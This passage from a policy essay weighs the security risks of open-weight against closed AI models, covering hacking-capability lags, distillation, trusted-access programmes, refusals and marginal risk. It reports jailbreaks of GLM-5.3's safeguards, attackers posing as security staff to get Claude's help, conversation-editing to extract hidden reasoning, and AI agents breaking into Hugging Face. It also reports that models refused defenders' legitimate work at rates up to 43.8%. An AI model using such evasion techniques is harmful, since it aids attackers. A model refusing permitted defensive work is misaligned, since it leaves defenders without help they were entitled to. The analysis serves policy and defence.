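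The lag also depends on the length of the task. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as the best closed models from February. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step, then stalled, and on average got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks, and they have no defenders who respond to an attack. But a harmful agent needs to link many steps together, so the longer lag on the network test is probably more relevant.

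In some subjects, open models barely trail closed ones. Zhang cites OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below a closed frontier model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Moonshot admits that Kimi K3 trails the top closed models overall, but CBS News reports that the company also says the model beat Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

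All these figures are for an attacker who can run the best open model. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that on the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. An operator who uses a small model to avoid renting from a cloud company therefore accepts a longer lag. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from up to a year earlier.

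### Spending more to make up for a weaker model

A well-funded attacker can make up some of the lag by letting the agent work longer. When researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex up to 10 million tokens for each hacking task it had failed, its time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The study also found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger token budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress. The open model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, GLM-5 with a large budget would do better than the best closed model with a small one.

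The attacker could also spend more on the closed model, but open models are cheaper to run. AISI estimates that an attempt on its simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts only help if some get further than others, and V4-Pro did worse on this test than a mid-range Claude model released seven months earlier.

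### The best closed model may not be available to an attacker

Measurements of the lag compare open models with the strongest closed ones, which an attacker may be unable to use for an attack. Apart from one distillation case, all the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos. Staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China) gave up collecting examples of Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic says they chose other models specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker.

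Restrictions on the strongest models therefore seem to work, at least for a few months and in the subjects they cover. They also leave an attacker to choose between the best closed model that will help with the attack and the best open one.

An open model may be better than a closed one. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. On a test that uses flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks from a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of cases, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in none.

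GLM-5.3 has safeguards, but simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model for hacking.

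Someone attacking companies with Opus 4.6 could therefore have switched to GLM-5.3 and got an agent that was better at exploiting software and couldn't be banned by any provider. In the earlier calculation of damage, the self-hosted agent was worth using only if it was nearly as harmful per day as the closed one. If it is more harmful per day, it does more damage even when the closed model's provider never notices the misuse. Anthropic's newer Opus models may be ahead of GLM-5.3 again, though they may also be harder to misuse.

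None of this applies to harms that the restrictions don't cover. The operators of the fake dating apps didn't need Fable, and they might not have earned much more with a stronger model.

### Removing the ability from the weights

Moonshot tried to limit its model's hacking ability in a way that would last after the model was published. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous version.

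The model now fails 19% of the test's tasks instead of the 9.5% it would have failed, but the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous version. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, since an agent that can find and repair an ordinary bug in a large program has most of what it needs to find a security flaw. Moonshot would have had to make the model worse at programming to remove that skill, and programming is one of the main things its customers pay for.

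Unlike Fable's classifiers, Moonshot's measure works on every copy, including those on an attacker's own machine. But an attacker can train the missing material back in or have an agent look it up. Although either takes some extra work, the attacker starts from a model that scored more than twice as high as its predecessor.

### The argument that the lag gives defenders time

If dangerous abilities reach closed models first, the lag can provide what AISI calls "preparation time". A provider can give the new model to defenders before anyone else, watch how people try to misuse it, and improve its safeguards and warnings. Companies can repair their systems before an open model gives everyone the same ability.

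Anthropic deliberately tried this with Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A comparable open model, GLM-5.3, came out in August, so the defenders had a head start of about four months.

When a closed model is released publicly, attackers can buy access on the same day as defenders, so defenders gain a head start only if they act on the new ability sooner. Until an open model with the same ability arrives, the provider can refuse attackers' requests, but this helps little if the provider rarely recognizes those requests.

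#### Whether providers see the misuse

Nobody knows how much misuse providers miss, and restricting a model makes it harder to observe how people would misuse it. If safeguards keep attackers off Fable and Mythos, Anthropic can't learn from real attacks and has to rely on its own tests and reports from trusted users.

Noticing a new kind of misuse early doesn't necessarily slow it down either. Anthropic described the largely autonomous espionage campaign by GTG-1002 in November 2025. By September 2026, it reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free software such as PentAGI now provides much of the same harness to anyone who downloads it. Defenders had about ten months' warning between the two reports, but many organisations evidently remained easy to break into.

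#### Whether defenders use the time

There are signs that they do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosed software flaws after Mythos. jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, describes an Epoch AI article in which Chauvin, Barry and colleagues argue that spending on the search rose at the same time, so the model's contribution is uncertain. This hardly matters to people who use the software, because they benefit from a fix whether the model or the extra spending led to it. But it matters for predicting how much defenders will gain from the next head start, which may come without the extra money.

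Users remain exposed to a known flaw until its fix reaches them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested what an attacker can do in that time. Mozilla publishes the code of its Firefox security fixes before it ships the update containing them. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from the published fixes and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a victim's files and steal saved logins. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

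Public fixes weaken the case for a head start, because attackers can use them to locate the flaws. Finding 10,000 flaws in four months produces many fixes, and an attacker with a capable open model can study each public one. Users who install updates immediately are safer than before, but those who take months may be worse off, since an attacker no longer has to discover the flaw independently. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a ransomware crew changes tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

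Companies could shorten the gap by shipping fixes as soon as the code is public, or by publishing the code later. Either change would make the same four-month lag more valuable.

#### Whether the lag lasts

AISI's figures suggest that the lag in hacking is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for the two it tested in 2026. Epoch AI found that the general lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Both changes are small compared with the differences between tests.

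Mozilla estimates that open models' time horizons double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This is a poor forecast, though, because followers can move faster than leaders without being able to overtake them. Mozilla also advocates for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

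Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage from training directly on their users' feedback. Developers who publish weights for others to run get much less of this feedback. The newsletter has also described open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

Open developers may also stop publishing their best work. Meta, once the best-known publisher of open weights, kept its Muse Spark model closed. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that the wait between a model's announcement and the publication of its weights has generally grown, increasingly for commercial reasons. A longer wait extends the period in which the developer can still refuse requests.

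However, a lasting lag protects only against abilities that attackers don't have yet. RedMonk argues that ordinary users just need a model that is good enough, and the same goes for many criminals. GTG-1002 ran its campaign with the Claude models available in September 2025. On AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Open models are therefore probably already good enough for a campaign like GTG-1002's, no matter how far ahead Fable 5.2 may be.

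### How distillation turns revocable access into permanent weights

The lag might stay short partly because open developers can learn from closed models. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model to produce similar answers. The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn how to work through a problem as well as the solution. Developers often distill their own models legitimately, to get a smaller model that costs less to run.

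The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities without receiving the teacher's weights, and its own weights belong to somebody else. The teacher's provider can ban the accounts that collected the answers, but it can't remove what the student has already learned. If the student's developer then publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw those abilities from the people who download them.

Distillation mostly doesn't copy the teacher model's safeguards. Classifiers, logs and bans are part of the provider's service, so a student model can't learn them from the teacher's answers. The student could in principle learn to refuse requests as the teacher does, but a developer who wants a capable model has little reason to train it on refusals. Anthropic says its safeguards do not transfer when another developer distils its models.

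Blocking questions about dangerous subjects doesn't fully solve the problem. In Anthropic's own experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contained little about either, because it had learned the more general ability to reason. The experiments also produced large gains from fewer exchanges than some Chinese companies have collected through networks of fraudulent accounts.

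Two of Anthropic's cases connect the collected answers to particular models. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning and, according to Anthropic, used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles and collected answers to them from another American company's AI. They used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those answers. Fable's safeguards kept its hacking abilities out of Zhipu's data, but Zhipu still got similar material elsewhere. A head start can therefore end when any one leading developer leaves a comparable model poorly protected.

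Anthropic has since made Claude's answers less useful for this purpose. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Starting with Fable 5.1, new API accounts also can't edit the earlier parts of a conversation that contains encrypted reasoning. Such edits were a common way of getting Claude to reveal that reasoning. Anthropic has observed no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, presumably because the public can't access them.

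It is unclear how much distillation improved the open models. Anthropic's evidence shows what its competitors collected and, in some cases, what they did with it, but not how good GLM-5.3 or Qwen would have been without it. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the collected answers, and only the accused companies have the data for that. These companies also have skilled researchers, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in attributing their progress to copying.

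Epoch AI's measurements give some reason to doubt that distillation has had a dramatic effect. The general lag was slightly longer in early 2026 than in previous years, even though Anthropic says three Chinese companies had already collected its models' answers on a large scale by February. But the largest campaign Anthropic has described, Alibaba's, ran from May to July, mostly after Epoch's measurements ended. The lag might also have grown much more without distillation, since closed models were improving quickly.

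Even if a provider could prove that a published model learned from its own, it might have trouble getting the weights taken down. @IT reports that developers complain of breached terms of service rather than copyright infringement, because it is legally unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights. Terms of service bind the customer who accepted them, so they give the provider a reason to close that customer's account or sue, but no obvious claim against a stranger who has downloaded the model.

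## What provider controls cost defenders

People who repair the damage from a break-in have to read the attacker's commands, take the malware apart and find the vulnerability that let the attacker in. Their requests to a model look much like the attacker's, so safeguards that hinder attacks can also hinder repairs. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026 while investigating the intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

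Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first sent the material to leading closed models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models. The staff then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. With its help, they reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys in hours rather than the usual days.

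Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* concludes that an effective defence would have been impossible without the switch. That seems too strong, since by Hugging Face's account the work would otherwise have taken days. Nobody has published how long the refusals delayed the work, but a few days matter a great deal if an intruder still has working passwords.

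OpenCode had similar trouble in October 2026, when attackers stole customers' API keys from it. Co-founder Dax Raad says the attackers kept trying to get into its systems for 48 hours. UA.News reports that the team was using AI agents for defence, and that models began to refuse when malicious code triggered their safety filters. OpenCode later gained access to Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, and Raad says the investigation went better after that. He gave no figures, but the case suggests that a closed model with fewer restrictions can solve the problem too.

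### How often models refuse defenders

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study of 2,390 prompts from an American student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2% of the prompts outright. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making a system more secure, 34.3% for malware analysis and 18.9% for incident response.

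The models refused no requests for log analysis, the task that Hugging Face couldn't get done. Vocabulary probably explains the difference. Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, and Hugging Face's logs were full of such material. Hugging Face also used newer models, which may have had stricter filters.

Refusals can do more harm when an agent is doing the work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), the paper behind Campbell's figures, points out that an agent may be unable to ask for clarification or get human guidance during a task. If an agent splits 17,000 events into 170 batches and the model refuses 18.9% of the batches, the investigators' timeline will be missing about 32 batches, likely the ones with the most attack commands.

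Telling the model that the user was a defender didn't solve the problem. A provider can't trust that claim anyway, because attackers can make it too. GTG-1002's operators got Claude's help by posing as employees of a security firm.

Safeguards can block defenders' work without reliably stopping attackers. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* counts only ten policy blocks in more than 1,000 attacker sessions, while the researchers hit several just building a tool to analyse the logs. But refusals do hinder some attackers. Hyrax's *DeepSeek Ran 460 Attacks Autonomously. Claude Said No* (2026) summarises a Unit 42 investigation of a hacker who first tried Claude Code and Codex, could use them only for peripheral tasks, and used a DeepSeek agent for the attacks. Dropping safeguards for everyone would save defenders time but also give this hacker a stronger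 agent.

### Refusals, bans and secret weights

People who cite the Hugging Face case in the debate over open models often treat three different obstacles as one.

| Obstacle | What happened at Hugging Face | What could help without publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its filters refuse a request | This blocked the analysis | Fewer refusals for vetted defenders |
| The provider bans the account | Hugging Face reported no ban | A quick appeal, or an account with a second provider |
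| The developer keeps the weights secret | Staff couldn't run the closed models on their own machines | Partial help from systems that hide customers' data from the provider's staff |

Both closed and open models can be set up to answer dangerous questions or to refuse them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' refusals for the test and switched off the classifiers it applies to customers. A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse, and a company that hosts one can add filters.

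The case is therefore mainly evidence about refusals, but it is also evidence about privacy. Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 in-house, neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left its systems. Using a closed model through an ordinary API would have sent both outside, even if the model refused nothing.

The case provides much less evidence about recall. If Zhipu had been able to switch off every copy of GLM-5.2, the investigation would have gone the same way unless Zhipu had done it during those few hours. Hugging Face benefited from the publication of the weights, which also makes recall impossible. That benefit can be weighed against the loss of recall, but it doesn't show that the loss itself helped anyone. Hugging Face also wrote that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

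### How trusted access works

Trusted access gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. The provider checks the applicant's identity and work in advance, so it doesn't have to guess from the wording of each request who is asking. It can still withdraw access later. The table compares the programmes for security work described in OpenAI's overview of Daybreak and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

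| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Blue tier, after an identity check, with a paid plan and a hardware security key | Defense tier, with a paid plan |
| Organisations | Blue tier for defence, or Red tier for authorised test attacks as well | Defense, Red Team or Specialized tier, the last reviewed with the US government |
| Time to a decision | No promised time | Seven business days, as a target |
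| Storage of requests | Approval doesn't include zero data retention | Retention required, with exceptions for some organisations |
| Work for clients | On systems whose owners have authorised it, but clients can't use the model themselves | Needs separate approval |

Daybreak Blue covers incident response and malware analysis, which is what Hugging Face and OpenCode needed, but it reduces refusals only on some models. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red approval. A small company that qualifies only for Blue therefore has to choose between the strongest model and one that refuses less.

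Not every defender qualifies for access. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a rejection. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal and political environment, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. That caution is reasonable because such a customer could use the model for attacks. But it might also make it harder for makers of drone components to get access, and the Russian group GTG-20006 has stolen from such companies.

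A victim that applies after a break-in may get its answer too late. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion in the week of Monday, July 13, and published its findings on July 16. Had it applied to Anthropic that Monday under the current target of seven business days, it could have waited until July 22 for a decision or a request for more information. Anthropic's Mythos model takes about five more business days to reach customers on outside cloud platforms, so they could have waited until about July 29. An earlier version of the programme had a target of two business days, which would have meant an answer by July 15, just about fast enough.

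OpenAI announced on July 21 that it had admitted Hugging Face. But Hugging Face is a well-known company that OpenAI's own agents had attacked, so an ordinary victim may not get the same treatment. After approval, an administrator still has to switch the access on, and individuals need a particular kind of security key that few people have on hand. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* warns that incomplete answers can cause delays, and a company in the middle of a break-in is likely to leave some answers incomplete.

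OpenAI urges defenders to apply now, while Hugging Face advises them to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines. A company with the money could sensibly do both. Bianco (2026), of Cisco's security research group Talos, writes in *The safety penalty* that most companies can't keep such a model ready, and that Hugging Face could switch at short notice because it hosts open models for a living. Bianco advises companies to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback. Security companies have started using several models and hosting open ones because of refusals, TechTarget reports in *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026).

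### The July 2026 argument over open models

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter to American policymakers from a group of technology companies, published on July 24. Most of it concerns competition, cost and customers' control over their own technology. On safety, the signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose a ban, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

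Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign.

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, with Hugging Face, Microsoft and many security companies among the founding members. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, Nvidia says that "the world needs both closed and open models" and, citing the Hugging Face case, asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It accepts that people can misuse open models but says this risk is "not unique to open systems". People can misuse closed models too, but a closed model's provider can cut off any misusers it finds.

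Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day in a statement that Anthropic published. He says the company has never sought a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agrees with much of the letter but disputes its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence takes years even when all goes well. Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says China would have to take part for this to work.

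Both sides could be right about their own examples, because defenders can't patch the human body the way they patch software. The letter's case for defenders is about cybersecurity, so it doesn't address Amodei's worry about biological viruses. His example, in turn, has little bearing on whether Hugging Face should have been able to run GLM-5.2.

The letter's argument that defenders need comparable models also supports trusted access, which can give defenders those models without giving them to attackers. Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue objects to trusted access. CNA quotes him as saying that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "not just a few selected ones". In the same article, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, argues that developers should "rethink the architecture of access rather than abandon safety". The disagreement is partly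 factual, because Delangue's objection would be much weaker if trusted access admitted nearly every honest defender within an hour.

All of these companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors that people need to run open models, and Anthropic sells a closed alternative to those models. The Next Web notes that the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3, so Anthropic can claim direct commercial harm.

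### Mistakes, monitoring and dependence

Besides refusing defenders' requests, a provider can cut off their access by mistake. OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. A researcher among them who was using it to investigate a break-in would have lost it through no fault of their own.

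Harmful accounts are rare, so even an accurate detector can flag many innocent ones. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts are harmful, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If the provider automatically banned every flagged account, it would remove 900 attackers and 999 honest customers. Human reviewers can correct many of these mistakes, but they slow the bans down. Defenders are among the hardest customers to judge because they handle malware too.

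To catch misuse, the provider also has to monitor legitimate users. Anthropic requires data retention for its vetted defenders to detect abuse within the programme. Defenders' requests can contain stolen passwords, customer records and details of a company's specific weaknesses, and anyone who broke into the provider's logs would find all of it in one place. OpenAI tells customers who appeal a blocked request not to send its support staff any secrets, attack targets or confidential third-party data. This protects the data, but customers then have to explain the problem without that evidence.

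Defenders who depend on a provider can lose access to a model if it is recalled. When the US government's order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, honest customers lost the model for nearly three weeks. According to Noqta, the security researcher Niels Provos cited that suspension as a reason to favour open weights in an essay a few days later. Provos argued that open weights run inside the user's own systems, let the user stay on one exact version, and can't be withdrawn by political order. The same irrevocability that lets a criminal keep running a copy of an open model also lets a hospital keep running its own.

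Withdrawals can also be routine. OpenAI will remove the API version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in February 2027, so its users have to move to another model by then. This is a nuisance for security teams that have tested their tools on it, but a few months' notice makes the move manageable. A company can guard against a sudden suspension by keeping accounts with two providers, unless a government order covers both.

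### When the gain would outweigh the loss

Suppose attackers would use a model to do $100 million of damage a year if its weights were public, and the provider's bans and warnings would prevent $30 million of that if the weights stayed private. Publishing the weights would then reduce total damage only if it helped defenders prevent more than $30 million a year that they couldn't have prevented otherwise.

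The total benefit to defenders needed to justify publishing the weights depends on how much of it they could already get through trusted access. If vetted defenders could get 80% of the benefit from the closed model, publication would add only the remaining 20%, and the total benefit would have to exceed $150 million. This is more than all the damage from attackers using the model, so publication could be justified only if defenders also used the model against other attacks. If trusted access provided only 20% of the benefit, because it was slow or turned most applicants away, $37.5 million would be enough. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a developer who wants to keep its weights closed has a strong reason to admit defenders quickly.

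The $30 million depends on how quickly the provider detects misuse. If the provider usually notices an attack only after the attack has ended, publishing the weights gives up very little.

Defenders also need the resources to use an open model. A bank with its own processors and a security team can do what Hugging Face did, but a small clinic probably can't. If the clinic rents an open model from a hosting company, its data again passes through someone else's computers. The clinic benefits mainly by installing fixes for flaws that better-equipped defenders find in the software it uses.

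Work like Hugging Face's doesn't require the best model available. GLM-5.2 was good enough to sort 17,000 events, although it trailed the strongest closed models by months on hacking tests. Anyone can already download it and will always be able to. The case is therefore a good argument for having some capable open-weight model, but a weaker one for publishing each stronger successor, which might improve log analysis only a little while making it much easier for attackers to break in.

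## Whether open release adds to the damage

Most arguments against publishing a capable model's weights rest on four premises:

1. The provider of a closed model detects and stops some harmful agents.
2. Publishing the weights takes that power away.
3. Attackers will use the published model.
4. Those attackers don't already have an equally good substitute.

If all four are true of the same attackers, publishing the weights increases the expected damage (the damage in each possible outcome, weighted by its probability). A spy agency that has its own equivalent model gains little from a release, and a swindler who never uses the model gains nothing. The argument leaves out defenders, who may benefit enough to make the release worthwhile anyway.

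### Objections to each premise

Open release gives up the provider's ability to stop a harmful agent, which matters even if providers succeed only some of the time. Anthropic, for example, closed the accounts behind a large dating fraud and warned organisations under attack by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Slow detection makes this loss smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Many break-ins take only hours, and OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face for about four days. Reading the requests doesn't always help either. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that searching software for flaws with a closed model isn't necessarily misuse.

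Another objection is that others besides the provider can intervene. Dries Buytaert, founder of the website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that open weights distribute control instead of eliminating it. For example, the company that builds an agent decides which actions need a person's approval. This helps with accidents, but an attacker who builds the agent won't restrict it. Most of the remaining controls work equally well against agents on closed models, so publishing the weights removes the provider's control and adds a new one only if the attacker uses a commercial host or rents processors.

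Attackers may also ignore the published model. All four of the agent-run campaigns that CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 used Claude, and TeamT5 had recorded no attack with the expensive Kimi K3. However, open release can add to the damage even if attackers use an open model only when a closed one refuses or costs too much. The hacker who could use Claude Code and Codex only for peripheral tasks fell back on a DeepSeek agent. Attackers are least likely to use the largest open models, which few criminals can afford to run.

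The premise about substitutes is the easiest to dispute. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who can't get something comparable elsewhere. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Defenders with few resources often can't, so withholding the model could delay them more than it delays the attackers.

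In Commey's mathematical model, each group finds a substitute after a random delay, which averages about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−t/average delay). After one year, that is 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. Publishing the weights immediately would therefore raise the chance of having the ability a year later by 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders.

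The best reply, from the same paper, concerns opportunistic attackers, who act only when it is easy. They have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so publication raises their chance of access by nearly 100 percentage points. These attackers can do real damage. One of the four operators CrowdStrike described had limited technical training and still got into several government domains.

Commey assumes the delays rather than measuring them. The paper compares four policies, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some combination of assumptions. It therefore can't show whether a particular model should be released, but it identifies what a developer would need to find out, above all how soon each group would get a substitute.

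### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it and applied them to two kinds of misuse as of early 2024.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, search for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
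| Existing risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools | People used Photoshop and face-swapping, and one bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' own searches | Websites cooperate to take the images down |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Real victims, and models that non-experts can use to depict a chosen person |
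| Ease of defending against it | AI also helps defenders | Stopping the models is generally infeasible, but websites can remove specialised versions |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already out |
| Conclusion | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

They also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had not completed all the steps. None of the six was enough to establish that open models had increased the risk, though that didn't make the studies wrong. Researchers had found, for instance, that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was available on the internet. A summary from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, calls one MIT study a "cautionary tale" because it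 didn't compare open models with closed models or web search.

MacCarthy cites a researcher who asked an open model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. The example establishes a threat but not a marginal risk, because MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer was correct or hard to find elsewhere.

#### How far later evidence fills the gap

The 2024 conclusion about software flaws is out of date. Vapor Panda and at least one other group have since used agents running mostly on open models to break into organisations. The assumption that defenders will have better access to the best tools is also doubtful now. It held for the companies that got Mythos Preview early, but not for Hugging Face when closed models refused to read its logs.

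These cases show that attackers succeed with open models, but not how much less they would have achieved without them. The four operators CrowdStrike described succeeded with Claude, so presumably some users of open models could have done the same. The most informative cases are those in which attackers first tried a closed model and couldn't use it, but very few are public.

Developers can also measure the difference in ability directly, as the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab did before it published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company trained versions of both to comply with harmful requests, as an attacker might, and tested their knowledge of weapons and hacking. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material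 risk beyond what existing open models posed.

This comparison is much better than most available in 2024, although it measures what a model can do in a test, not what criminals would do with it. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

There is now good evidence that people have used open models to do harm through hacking, but only rough evidence of how much the release of any one model added. For sexual images, the 2024 conclusion still holds. Even a complete assessment wouldn't be enough to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues say that their steps don't show how to weigh the added risk against the benefits, and don't cover unforeseen dangers.

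### When the baseline moves

Thinking Machines compared Inkling with open models that people could already download, which was a sensible way to find out whether publishing Inkling would change much. But the next developer can compare its model with Inkling, and the developer after that can compare its own with that newer model. If each of ten releases increases the expected damage by 8%, an increase a reviewer might well accept, the ten together more than double it.

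*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers not to compare a model only with others already available, a practice it calls a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the problem to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up, an image it takes from Alaga and Chen (2025). Developers also choose different baselines, such as human performance or competitors' models, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

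The baseline also rises as closed models improve. Tse and colleagues recommend the strictest checks for releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter ones for releases well below them. At the current pace, a model well below the best closed models in 2028 could easily be more dangerous than any model available today. Tse and colleagues partly correct for this by also setting fixed limits on dangerous abilities and asking developers to regularly review how much risk has built up across releases.

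Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do at the start of 2024, would show the total increase in risk but would be a poor guide to a single release. If nine equally capable models are already public, blocking the tenth prevents almost nothing, even if the ten together are disastrous. A developer deciding about one model therefore needs to know its marginal risk. A government writing a rule for all developers needs to know the total, because a rule that allows every release adding less than 10% doesn't limit the total.

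### The value of being able to change course

Economists studied irreversible decisions long before open weights existed. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered projects whose environmental costs are uncertain. A cleared forest can't be restored, so someone who leaves it standing for now can learn more about its value before deciding whether to clear it. Counting only the expected cost therefore makes clearing it now look better than it is.

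The advantage of deciding later is called quasi-option value, or simply option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives three conditions for it: the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and you can learn something by waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses it as E[max] − max[E], the expected value of choosing the best action after learning the outcome minus the expected value of the best action you could commit to today.

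Releasing a model has the same asymmetry. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) presents an economic model in which a company decides in each period whether to open its AI model irreversibly or keep it closed and choose again in the next.

#### A worked example

Suppose a model brings a benefit of $10 million a year for five years, but there is a 10% chance that it also causes $150 million of harm a year. People would recognise the harm after one year. The example ignores discounting. The developer can either publish the weights or offer the model as a service, which it would withdraw once the harm was recognised.

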